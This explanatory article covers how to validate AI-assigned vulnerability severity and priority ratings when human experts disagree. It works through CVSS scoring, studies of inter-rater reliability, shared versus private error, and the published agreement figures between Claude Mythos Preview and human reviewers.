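# Validating AI severity and priority ratings when the experts disagree

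## What ordinal risk ratings are and what agreement can show

An ordinal risk rating puts something into one of a few ordered categories, or bands, such as low, medium, high and critical. Security teams rate software flaws this way, hospitals rate patients arriving in the emergency department, and companies rate incidents. The ratings help people who have more work than time decide what to look at first. AI systems now produce many of these ratings, and the people who build and study these systems mostly validate the ratings by asking human experts to rate the same items and counting how often the system gives the same band. But the experts often disagree with each other.

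A flaw in Temporal Server illustrates the difficulty. Temporal Server is an open-source program that runs long multi-step jobs, called workflows, for other software. Several teams can share one installation, each with its own isolated area, called a namespace. In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found that the server checked the namespace's ID in a batch request but not its name, then used the name to carry out the request with the server's own administrator rights. A user of one namespace could therefore delete workflows in another. Claude rated the flaw critical, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026). It had worked from the code alone, and nobody had reproduced the attack when Anthropic sent its report. Temporal Technologies, the company that maintains the server, gave the flaw a low score of 2.3 out of 10, which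 is recorded in *CVE-2026-5199 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

Temporal had reasons for its low score. An attacker needs write access to some namespace on the same installation and has to know or guess the IDs of the victim's workflows, and the attack works only if the server's internal components have rights across namespaces. Anthropic's report doesn't mention workflow IDs. Temporal's entry went public on 1 April, five weeks before Anthropic sent that report, so the low score was apparently not a response to the critical one. But the flaw also affected Temporal's own hosted service, and a customer there might not call it low if a stranger had deleted their workflows.

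Anthropic (2026) attributes such gaps to maintainers applying rules particular to their project, which Claude does not have when it rates, so one maintainer's critical can be another's low. If so, neither side need have made a mistake. Both could also be wrong if the flaw is a medium. The disagreement shows only that critical and low cannot both be the right answer to the same question. The case is not isolated. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, counted 27 flaws that Claude had found and rated. Maintainers and independent scorers arrived at a different band for 14 of them.

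### Order without distances

The ratings low, medium, high and critical are ordinal, meaning that only their order is defined. Critical is worse than high, but there is no definition of how much worse, or of whether the difference between them is the same as the difference between low and medium.

The average of two ordinal ratings has no fixed meaning, because it depends on how the bands are numbered, and the bands determine only the order of the numbers. Suppose one rater says low and another says critical. Numbering the four bands 1, 2, 3, 4 gives an average of 2.5, halfway between medium and high. Numbering them 1, 2, 4, 8, to treat each band as twice as bad as the one below it, gives 4.5, a little above high. Using the midpoints of the bands on the usual 0-to-10 scale for software flaws (2.0 for low, 9.5 for critical) gives 5.75, which is medium.

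Some summaries of ordinal ratings don't depend on how the bands are numbered. One is the number of flaws that a rater put at high or above. Another is the median, which is the middle rating once the ratings are in order. For example, the median of low, low and critical is low. (Two raters who differ have no middle rating, which is one practical reason for asking three.) But reporting that an AI is "0.6 bands too high on average" assumes that the steps between bands are equal. Weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, has the same problem because somebody has to choose the weights.

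### Severity and priority

Severity is how bad the consequences are if a flaw or condition takes effect. Priority is how soon a given organisation should act, and it depends on likelihood, exposure and resources as well as severity. A medium flaw that attackers are already using on a payment server probably needs fixing before the next maintenance day, while a critical flaw on an isolated test machine can wait until then.

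Priority scales are ordinal too, but their bands stand for actions. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, a guide to one method for deciding how to handle software flaws, lists four: defer (do nothing at present), scheduled (fix during regular work), out-of-cycle (move faster, perhaps with extra resources) and immediate (use everything available, and pause normal operations if necessary). Ratings from low to critical usually mean severity, but *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier researchers' complaint that companies often read a severity score directly as a measure of risk.

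An expert thinking of her own servers may rate priority while the AI rates severity, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. Even two people who both rate severity may be assessing different things. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, explains that NVD scores a flaw as a worst case in the broadest sense, whereas Red Hat scores the component as its own products build and use it.

### How CVSS turns judgments into a band

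Most published severity ratings for software flaws come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, maintains it. Under the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, a scorer makes eight judgments about a flaw, and each answer except the one on scope has a fixed weight.

| Judgment | What the scorer decides | Answers and weights |
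|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away can someone attack? | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must another person do something? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
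| Scope (S) | Does the damage cross into a component under a different security authority? | Unchanged or Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information gets out? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker alter? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How much stops working? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The first four rows concern how easy the attack is, so "severity" in CVSS is somewhat broader than the badness of the consequences. When scope is unchanged, the formula runs:

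Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, with any fraction of a tenth rounded up

If scope has changed, the formula uses a different impact curve, raises the weights for low and high privileges, and multiplies the total by 1.08. A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

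Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the network take complete control of a program without an account or another person's help. Scorers write their judgments as a string of abbreviations called a vector, which here begins AV:N/AC:L, for Attack Vector Network and Attack Complexity Low. Scope is Unchanged, and confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High. Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, and exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, or critical. If a second scorer agrees on everything except that a user must first open a file, UI becomes Required, exploitability falls to 2.84, and the score is 8.8, so one judgment moves the rating from critical to high. The same can happen lower on the scale. FIRST's sample vector for a flaw that needs administrator-like privileges and does slight damage scores 3.8 (low), and changing only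 the privileges from High to Low raises the score to 5.4 (medium).

Because the formula is fixed, two scorers who reach different scores must have differed in a judgment or in arithmetic. AI systems make both kinds of mistake. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports that two language models gave 9.8 for a vector whose correct score is 10.0. Anyone who has the AI's vector can recalculate the score and see which judgment is in dispute. Anthropic published only a severity band for the Temporal flaw, so nobody outside the company can check Claude's "critical" rating this way.

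Despite its decimals, a CVSS score is closer to a ranking than to a measurement like temperature. FIRST's working group assigned real vulnerabilities to low, medium, high or critical, and then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula's parameters so that the scores matched those bands. They could not make every score fit, so they accepted deviations of up to half a point. As a result, a combination they regarded as high can score 9.3, which the cut-offs make critical. The eight judgments allow 2,592 combinations, which share at most 101 scores. Earlier critics, quoted by Wunder and colleagues, say that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified". Even if they are wrong, an AI that reproduced every CVSS band perfectly would have reproduced a formula that its makers fitted to expert opinion. The bands are also a convention. According to NVD, version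 2.0 had no critical band and rated everything from 7.0 up as high.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) raised the number of judgments from eight to eleven and kept the same cut-offs. It dropped Scope, and scorers instead rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems beyond it. User Interaction now separates passive involvement, such as visiting a malicious page, from active steps, such as importing a file in a particular way. A new judgment, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that depend on how the system is running, while Attack Complexity now covers only defences the attacker must get round. Radical Notion's *CVSS 4.0 vs 3.1* also lists a new scoring model, built on groups of similar vectors called MacroVectors.

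The same judgments can fall in different severity bands under different versions of CVSS. Temporal used version 4.0, and converting its judgments as closely as possible to version 3.1 gives a score of 4.2 if scope is unchanged and 4.9 if it has changed, both medium. FIRST also tells scorers to assume whatever configuration an attack needs, so it is arguable whether the condition about internal rights should have lowered Temporal's score at all.

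### Reliability, validity and shared error

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same item agree, whether they come from different people or from one person on different days. Wunder and colleagues found that CVSS users have trouble rating consistently. Validity is how well a rating captures what it is supposed to measure, and a perfectly reliable rating can still be invalid.

Imagine four flaws whose correct bands are known, because someone has since attacked each of them under controlled conditions and measured the damage.

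| Flaw | Correct band | Expert | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | medium | medium | low |
| 2 | low | medium | medium | low |
| 3 | medium | high | high | medium |
| 4 | high | critical | critical | high |

The expert and the first AI agree on all four ratings, but both are wrong each time. Their exact agreement is 100%, and their kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, is 1. The second AI is right on all four and therefore never agrees with the expert. Anyone choosing between the two systems by agreement would choose the less accurate one.

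What has gone wrong is easier to see if a rating is written as a sum. Treat it, for the moment, as a number:

rating = truth + shared error + private error

Private error affects one rater's score for one item, for instance because the rater missed a line or was tired. Shared error affects all the raters, for instance because they learned the same rule of thumb or read the same misleading report. Averaging many raters' scores removes most of the private error but none of the shared error. If a flaw's true score is 5.0 and every expert overrates flaws of its kind by 2 points, the average score from a hundred experts will be very close to 7.0, and the experts will appear to agree strongly.

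Agreement statistics cannot separate the truth from the error raters share, because both make raters' scores rise and fall together. Suppose each score is the sum of the truth, the shared error and the rater's own error, which vary independently with variances (a measure of spread) of 4, 4 and 2. The correlation between two raters is the variance they have in common divided by the total variance, (4 + 4)/10 = 0.8. If the variances are instead 8, 0 and 2, there is no shared error, but the correlation between raters is still 0.8. A single rater's correlation with the truth, however, is 0.63 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

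This kind of shared error occurs in practice. Feng and colleagues gave eight language models 240 reports of software flaws, written by outside researchers hoping for a reward, for which researcher and vendor had agreed on a vector. When the prompt included one worked example, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The eight models therefore produced at most eight correct low ratings in total, and since a majority vote needs five on the same report, it could have got at most one of the 25 right. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. But Feng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the reports, which dwell on what a flaw could lead to, and to the models' treatment of missing information as the worst case. A human expert in a hurry might well make the same errors on the same report.

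Agreement can still be good evidence that a rating is correct, depending on how accurate the raters are and whether their errors are independent. Suppose an AI and an expert each give the correct band for 70% of flaws and, when wrong, are equally likely to pick any of the other three bands. If their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of flaws, made up of 49% where both are right and 3% where they make the same mistake. When they agree, they are therefore right 94% of the time, compared with 70% for either alone. If the AI has instead learned to reproduce the expert's every rating, they agree on all flaws, but the shared answer is still right only 70% of the time. If the errors are independent but the expert guesses at random, they agree on a quarter of flaws, and the AI is right on 70% of those, so agreement adds no evidence that its rating is correct.

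Agreement with experts is evidence that an AI's ratings are correct only to the extent that the experts are right and their errors are independent of the AI's. Training the AI on the experts' past ratings weakens that independence, as does showing experts the AI's rating before they give their own. Anthropic reports that Claude's band matched an outside security firm's on 88.0% of 1,868 findings. How strongly this figure supports the correctness of Claude's ratings depends on how often the firms were right and whether their reviewers chose a band before seeing Claude's.

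## How far human experts agree when they score the same vulnerability

Before using an expert's rating as the standard for an AI, evaluators need to know whether a second expert would have given the same rating. For CVSS, the most detailed evidence comes from Wunder and colleagues, who asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score real flaws under version 3.1 in the winter of 2020–21. The participants had used CVSS for six and a half years on average. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two sets of four flaws, so that 97 people scored the first set and 99 the second. They took the correct answers from similar cases in FIRST's published scoring examples.

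The eight flaws aren't a representative sample. The researchers asked experienced scorers which common kinds of flaw cause disagreement, and over which judgments, then picked flaws of those kinds. They concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, so the study probably overstates how much scorers disagree on those three for ordinary flaws. It provides little evidence on the other five judgments, which the researchers left out because the answers depend heavily on how an organisation has installed the software. Agreement on those five may well be worse.

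### Where the scorers split

Two of the flaws involved a malicious file that reaches the victim over the internet, one through the Chrome browser and one through the PDF reader Adobe Acrobat. Two others were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a website. In the "reflected" kind, the victim has to click a link the attacker has prepared, while in the "stored" kind, the code is saved on the site and runs for everyone who visits.

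| Judgment | Flaw | Participants' answers | Answer based on FIRST's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Chrome download | about 70% Network, 30% Local | Network |
| Attack Vector | Acrobat download | about 60% Local, 40% Network | Local |
| Attack Vector | Interception of network traffic | about 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | Network |
| User Interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% Required | Required |
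| User Interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% Required | Required |
| Scope | Both cross-site scripting flaws | about 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | Changed |
| Scope | Chrome, Acrobat and a database flaw | about 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | Unchanged |

FIRST's rule for download flaws doesn't quite settle the matter. Its user guide calls an attack local if one program receives the malicious data over the network and passes it to another program that contains the flaw, which fits Acrobat. But its examples recommend Network if the victim could load the file either over a network or from local media, which can also be true of a PDF. FIRST clearly counts visiting the page as user interaction for stored cross-site scripting, but this rule is little known. One participant wrote, "At the moment I'm in the UI:R camp", which suggests that they might answer differently later.

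Scope produced the worst result. About 60% of participants chose Unchanged whether the correct answer was Changed or Unchanged, so their answers contained almost no information about the flaws. One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." A majority vote would have returned Unchanged for all five flaws, which was right for three and wrong for two.

Whether a disagreement changes the severity band depends on which judgment is in dispute. The earlier example, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control once a user opens a file, scores 8.8. If a second scorer chooses Local instead of Network, the score falls to 7.8, but both scores are in the high band. If the second scorer says Scope has changed, the score rises to 9.6, which is critical. With a 60/40 split on Scope, two scorers picked at random would put this flaw in different bands 48% of the time,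 even if they agreed on everything else.

Wunder and colleagues summarised agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random answers would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. Stored cross-site scripting got 0.02 on User Interaction, and the five Scope results were all below 0.1. On Attack Vector, the interception flaw got 0.75 and Chrome only 0.33, although the answers were split in much the same way. The coefficient treats the four Attack Vector answers as equally spaced, so Network is one step from Adjacent and two from Local. Nobody has shown that the spacing is equal, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.33 partly reflects this assumption.

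Each set also contained a weakness that does no damage by itself. One was a missing setting that would make cross-site scripting harder to exploit, and the other was a server that reveals which software version it runs. The specification assigns 0 to a flaw that causes no damage, but fewer than 10% of participants gave either weakness that score. One participant reported arbitrarily choosing Physical as the attack vector to force a low result, so the metric values in a vector do not always show how the scorer reached the score.

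### The same person nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 participants volunteered to score again. Each received two flaws they had scored nine months earlier, mixed with two that were new to them. Of the 59 people, 68% put at least one of the two old flaws in a different band than before. The share of individual ratings that changed was 43% (51 of 118). These figures are consistent, because if each rating independently has a 43% chance of changing, someone who gives two ratings has a 68% chance of changing at least one.

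Of the 51 changes, 27 were upwards and 24 downwards, so people had not become stricter or more lenient as a group. This is roughly the pattern private error would produce. The result is again on the pessimistic side, because the researchers repeated flaws whose scoring had gone badly the first time and both harmless weaknesses. The share of changed ratings ran from 34% for the server that reveals its version to 56% for the missing setting. Even so, an AI that gave the same band as one of these scorers on 57% of these flaws would have matched the scorer about as well as the scorer matched their own earlier ratings.

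### Whether training and experience help

Wunder and colleagues found no detectable link between participants' scoring accuracy and their years of using CVSS, their opinion of their own knowledge, or their attendance at a FIRST training course. This suggests that using only experienced scorers may not reduce the disagreement much. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, as were people who could correctly answer seven questions based on those documents. Together, all the personal factors they tested explained only 12% of the variation in accuracy.

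One of the seven questions concerned Availability. According to the user guide, this judgment covers whether the affected service keeps working, not whether its data remain available. Only 38% of the participants, who were working professionals, answered correctly, and 57% made the same mistake of including the data. About 30% had never read the documentation.

Experience looked more useful in Allodi and colleagues (2018), *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*. They recruited 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students with three to four years of it, and 19 security professionals. Everyone attended the same introductory seminar, then had 90 minutes to score the same 30 flaws using only the short public descriptions. Allodi and colleagues compared the answers with those of FIRST's own CVSS working group. According to Wunder and colleagues,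 they left out Scope because the group's members disagreed about its correct value.

Training helped on most judgments. The untrained students got Attack Complexity wrong 47% of the time, compared with 35% for both the trained students and the professionals. The professionals clearly outperformed the trained students only on User Interaction, which they got wrong 28% of the time, while both groups of students got it wrong 45% of the time. Among the professionals, each extra year of experience cut errors on User Interaction and Privileges Required by about a fifth, but that estimate is based on the 13 people who filled in a questionnaire. Most errors were a single step on the scale, and the resulting severity scores were only slightly off. One untrained student got all seven judgments wrong on a flaw in Microsoft's fax software but reported being confident.

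The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Allodi and colleagues tested people who were new to version 3 and spent about three minutes on each flaw. General security knowledge would help them understand a terse description. Participants in the later study already had that knowledge, but they faced questions whose answers under FIRST's rules an expert could not guess. More experience doesn't help much with such questions unless it includes reading the rules.

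Wunder and colleagues picked contentious vulnerabilities, whereas Allodi and colleagues drew theirs at random from the 100 that FIRST's working group had used to define the standard, so the error rates from Allodi and colleagues are a better guide to an ordinary mixture. Holm and Afridi (2015), as summarised by Wunder and colleagues, asked 384 people to score vulnerabilities, most drawn at random from the NVD, under version 2 of the standard, and 38% of the evaluations fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. Version 2 had only three bands, so there were fewer ways to differ than there are now.

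A more recent test, in the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), compared vectors rather than bands. Three of the office's own cybersecurity specialists scored 69 randomly sampled flaws under version 3.1, with two of them scoring each flaw. The two vectors were identical for 8 of the 69 flaws, or 12%. None of the scores came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, and NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that a colleague checks every score. The inspectors describe severity scores as consistent 12% of the time, which is too harsh because different vectors can produce the same score. Identical vectors also require agreement on all eight judgments. If two people agreed on each judgment 77% of the time, and the judgments were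 independent, their vectors would match only 12% of the time. The inspectors also tried an AI model and found it about as inconsistent.

### When two databases score the same flaw

Experiments show how individuals score flaws in a few minutes, but published scores come from organisations, which can discuss and review each case. The CVE programme, which gives every publicly known flaw an identifier, authorises outside bodies called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to register flaws, and many of them also provide scores. There were 458 CNAs by mid-2025. Most are software vendors, and the rest include security researchers, open-source projects and national response teams. Until recently the NVD also scored the same flaws, so a very large number have two scores.

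Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, collected 44,180 flaws that both the NVD and a CNA had scored under version 3.1. They counted how many judgments differed between each flaw's two vectors and took the median for each CNA. The median was at least one for 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), a share that counts a CNA with a handful of flaws as much as one with thousands. Disagreement was also common among individual flaws. Of the 43,997 used in a later regression, 26,931 (61%) had received two different scores.

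Disagreement with the NVD varied widely among CNAs. VulDB, a vulnerability database, typically differed on three judgments and Samsung's mobile division on two, while Oracle came closest to full agreement. Among the 20 largest CNAs, the disagreements were mainly over the three impact judgments and Privileges Required.

Even a single organisation sometimes scored flaws inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues grouped flaws whose descriptions were word for word the same and found that Microsoft had given differing vectors within 207 of 291 groups. Microsoft writes its descriptions from templates, so some of these flaws were really different. When Zhang and colleagues also required the same type of weakness and the same product, 75 of the remaining 159 groups still had differing vectors. Cisco's vectors differed in only 8 of 138 groups, but the NVD's vectors for the same flaws differed in 61. *The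 Flaw Within* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) had found the same problem across the NVD, where 528 of 2,234 groups with identical descriptions had inconsistent scores.

These comparisons also suggest that the two sets of scores are not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the odds of disagreement were about eight times higher when the CNA published first than when the NVD did. For vendors, their coefficients imply odds a little under three times higher. The most likely explanation is that many CNAs looked at the NVD's score before publishing their own, while NVD analysts checked CNA scores less often or followed them less closely. Some of the agreement between the databases is therefore probably copying, so a matching score from the NVD and a CNA is weaker evidence than the same score reached by two people separately.

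The differences between sources are regular enough for a model to learn. Zhang and colleagues retrained CVSS-BERT, a language model that predicts each judgment from a flaw's description, and tested it separately on each CNA's scores after removing any description that appeared in both training and test data. Its accuracy fell across the board. On User Interaction, it dropped by about 40% for flaws scored by Wordfence, a company that tracks flaws in WordPress websites. A model that does poorly on one source's ratings may have learned another source's habits instead. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences that mention CVSS, and judged that divergent scores could substantially affect the results of 25. Seven of those used CVSS scores as the correct answers in an evaluation.

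### Why scorers differ

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues sent examples of divergent scores to the NVD and six CNAs, asked for explanations, and then discussed them with seven more experts at a meeting of FIRST's CVSS group. They found eight recurring causes, which overlap a good deal. These causes and the findings of the other studies can be sorted into five groups.

Some disagreement comes from unclear scoring rules. Scope is the obvious example, and one CNA blamed ambiguity in the specification. Attack Complexity in CVSS version 3.1 covers both defences and conditions on the target system, and scorers can reasonably weigh these differently. Where the rules are vague, scorers tend to split into stable groups that interpret them differently.

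Experts can score the same vulnerability differently because they have different facts. NVD analysts use only public information, while a vendor may have the source code and a working attack. Several of the eight causes concern this gap: descriptions too thin to support a judgment, information that only the CNA has, and CNAs that explain their reasoning only when a judgment is unusual. An analyst who lacks a fact may assume the worst case, which raises the score.

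A 2019 flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated packages called containers, shows how strongly the text influences the scorer. The scorers below gave identical answers on the other six judgments. The scores are calculated from the vectors.

| Scorer | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
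| Two analysts who had carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical each maintain a version of Linux. SUSE and Red Hat published one description of the flaw and rated Attack Complexity as High, while the NVD and Canonical published another and rated it as Low. The two analysts, who had made the attack work on Canonical's version, said that it requires administrator rights inside the container, but none of the four organisations had rated Privileges Required as High. The analysts' score still equalled Red Hat's because two opposite differences between their ratings cancelled out. All five sets of ratings fall in the high band, so comparing only the bands would have shown perfect agreement.

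Experts may also score the same flaw differently because they make different assumptions about how the software is used. A supplier may, like Red Hat, score the flaw as it exists in its own product, where some protection is on by default. One CNA cited SELinux, a Linux security feature that limits what a compromised program can do. Someone scoring the original code would not count that protection. Zhang and colleagues regard such a difference as correct rather than as an error. Whether a validation study should do the same is a separate question.

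Experts with different appetites for risk may score the same flaw differently when it can be attacked in more than one way. One CNA described a flaw with a difficult attack and an easier one that only affects availability, and said it had scored the attack with the greater impact. Others may combine details of both attacks into one vector. If they take the ease of one and the damage of the other, the score describes an attack that nobody can carry out.

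Incentives might also affect scores. NIST officials told the Office of Inspector General, without providing evidence, that organisations submitting flaws may supply biased scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers who hope for a reward may emphasise a flaw's impact. They also conclude that vendors score 1.2 points above the NVD when the two disagree, which would be odd if vendors were playing down their own flaws. But their regression doesn't support that conclusion. It adds 1.2 points for a vendor to a starting point 1.5 points below the NVD, so a vendor's predicted score is still slightly below the NVD's.

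**Slips.** People misread, mistype and paste the wrong text. Three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup program, have the same description in the NVD but scores of 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. Zhang, Cai and colleagues checked the original reports and found that the scores were right but the description fitted only the first flaw. They suspect that an analyst copied it to the other two. Different scores for identical descriptions are therefore not always scoring mistakes. Slips probably also explain some of the changes of mind in the nine-month follow-up, although some of those people may have been undecided about the rule.

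Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement each cause produces. In the 12 cases that Zhang and colleagues present, thin descriptions and unequal information come up most often, five times each, but they chose the cases as illustrations. The proportions matter when combining several experts' ratings. Adding scorers helps with slips, which mostly differ from one scorer to the next. It may not help when facts are missing, because all the scorers can make the same worst-case assumption. When the rules are unclear, adding scorers shows which interpretation is more common, but the Scope results show that the more common one can be wrong.

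### Agreement since 2025, and under CVSS 4.0

Zhang and colleagues report that agreement has improved. Before 2025, 48% of CNAs typically differed from the NVD on at least one judgment, and from February 2025 to March 2026 only 16% did (27 of 174). Both figures count flaws that only the CNA had scored as perfect agreement, which is why the 48% is lower than the 73% above. Zhang and colleagues reason that people who use the database will take a lone CNA score as one the NVD accepts.

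But the NVD was changing its practice during the same period. According to the Office of Inspector General, NIST began in June 2025 to skip flaws that somebody else had already scored, though not consistently. Every flaw it skipped would count as an agreement. Zhang and colleagues think better descriptions may explain the improvement. Descriptions did get longer, with the share of ten words or fewer falling from over 20% to 2.4%, but the rate of inconsistent scoring rose among descriptions of 10 to 30 words. Comparing only the flaws that both sides had scored would show how much of the improvement is real.

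Such comparisons are becoming harder to make. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely score a flaw if the CNA had already supplied a score. It would also stop routinely analysing flaws outside certain priority groups, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, analysts may still add a score if they notice that the existing one lacks support in the CVSS guidelines or in public information, and users can ask for one. The rule may change again. Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026) reports that NIST was seeking public input on modernising the database in August. By November the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which sponsors the CVE programme, had a new framework for the programme, which O'Flaherty's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) covers.

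The double ratings collected up to 2025 came from an NVD that tried to score everything. Those made since April 2026 exist largely because an analyst thought the first score was wrong or a user wanted a second opinion, so they will contain more disagreement than a random sample would. A researcher who compares an AI with both scores on these more recently rescored flaws will be testing it on unusually contentious cases. A flaw with only a CNA's score has been rated once, and the lack of a second score does not show that the NVD agreed with the first.

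All the agreement figures above come from version 2, 3.0 or 3.1 of CVSS. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to work for version 4.0 but did not apply it, so their results don't show whether the newer version has made scorers more consistent. It may have, because version 4.0 drops Scope and splits Attack Complexity and User Interaction into finer judgments. But FIRST's CVSS group spent several meetings after the release clarifying User Interaction and revised its user guide, so the new wording had not settled how to score that metric. The NVD may not produce much evidence about agreement under version 4.0, because its published procedure has analysts assign scores under version 3.1.

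If anyone measures agreement under version 4.0, the whole-vector figures won't be comparable with the older ones, because scorers make eleven judgments instead of eight and have more chances to differ. If two scorers agreed on each judgment 77% of the time, as in the calculation for the inspectors' test, they would produce identical vectors for about 6% of flaws instead of 12%, even though they were just as consistent on each judgment.

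## Choosing the reference raters and collecting their ratings

Before calculating agreement, an evaluator has to decide what the human raters will rate, who they are, which items they receive, and what they know about the AI's answer. These decisions can change the agreement figure considerably. In Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in open-source software, four published comparisons between April and November 2026 measured Claude's severity ratings against human ones, and agreement ranged from 48% to 89%.

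### Four figures from one programme

Claude searches a project's code for flaws and rates the severity of each one it reports. Some findings go to one of six outside security firms, whose staff try to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

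*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared contractors' severity bands with Claude's on 198 reports. The bands matched for 89% of the reports and were within one band of each other for 98%. Bruce Schneier and David Lie replied in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the 89% was impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic had not said how often Claude reported flaws that did not exist. Such false alarms were probably left out of the 198. If they had been counted as disagreements of more than one band, they could have made up at most 2% of the reports, but a month later reviewers were rejecting over 9% of Claude's serious findings as not real.

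Echo's count, mentioned earlier, used different raters, maintainers and independent CVSS scorers, for the 27 flaws that had public CVE identifiers in May. According to Help Net Security, Claude rated eight critical, 15 high and four medium, while the human raters rated one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. By this standard, Claude rated 13 flaws too high and one, in the command-line tool jq, too low. The human raters agreed with only one of its eight critical ratings. Exact agreement was 13 out of 27, or 48%. The sample is small, but if the 27 were a random draw, the true rate would probably lie between 31% and 66%, so chance alone does not explain the gap from 89%.

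Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports on 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical and people then checked. The firms did most of the checking and Anthropic's staff did a small part. The checkers judged 1,587 of the findings real (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). The fourth figure is the 88.0% exact agreement already mentioned, which Anthropic published in November.

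| Comparison | Findings | Human raters | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 198 reviewed reports, mostly severe ones | Contractors | Probably left out | 89% in the same band |
| Echo's count | 27 flaws with public CVE identifiers | Maintainers and independent scorers | None, since all 27 were published | 48% in the same band |
| May | 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical | Six firms, and Anthropic for a few | Counted as failures | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
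| November | 1,868 findings of all bands on the disclosure ledger | Six firms | Largely left out | 88.0% in the same band |

### Which findings count

Of the 1,752 findings in the May figure, 165 were false alarms and 493 were real but not confirmed as high or critical. Leaving out the false alarms raises the share confirmed as high or critical from 62.4% to 69%. Exact agreement on these findings must have been lower still, because a flaw that Claude called critical and a firm called high counts as confirmed.

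The November table covers a different set of findings, only those that a firm had reviewed and that appear on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings the company has reported or plans to report. That excludes nearly all false alarms and everything Anthropic sent to maintainers directly. It also excludes most of the real flaws, since the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by 2 November and the table covers 1,868.

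Those 1,868 are probably not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes reporting critical and high flaws. Suppose Claude rates two flaws high, and the firm agrees about one but lowers the other to medium. The first is reported to the maintainers and added to the ledger, while the second stays in the backlog, so the table leaves out the disagreement.

The published counts suggest that this happened often. Claude had called 1,430 findings in the November table high or critical, and the firms rated only 57 of them below high. But by May, reviewers had declined to confirm 493 real findings as high or critical. The November table covers discoveries from the same months and later ones, so at least 436 of those cases are missing from it. Some may be duplicates that nobody rated, and firms may have revised a few ratings. Unless this explains most of the 436, the 88.0% figure overstates how often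 the firms agreed with Claude about the real flaws they reviewed.

The May figure has its own selection problem. Anthropic multiplied the 6,202 findings that Claude had rated high or critical by 62.4% and estimated that nearly 3,900 would hold up. The estimate is correct only if the 4,450 unreviewed findings resemble the 1,752 reviewed ones. Echo doubts that the reviewed findings were a random sample. If the strongest findings were reviewed first, a smaller share of the rest will hold up.

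### Context and role

Help Net Security attributes Claude's overrating to facts that are hard to see in source code, such as how people deploy the software and what access an attacker needs first. One of its two examples is the Temporal flaw, which Claude rated critical and Temporal rated low. The article says the attacker's namespace must already hold a privileged internal credential. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), describes an attack that requires less access, since the privileged credentials belong to the server's own worker process and not to the attacker.

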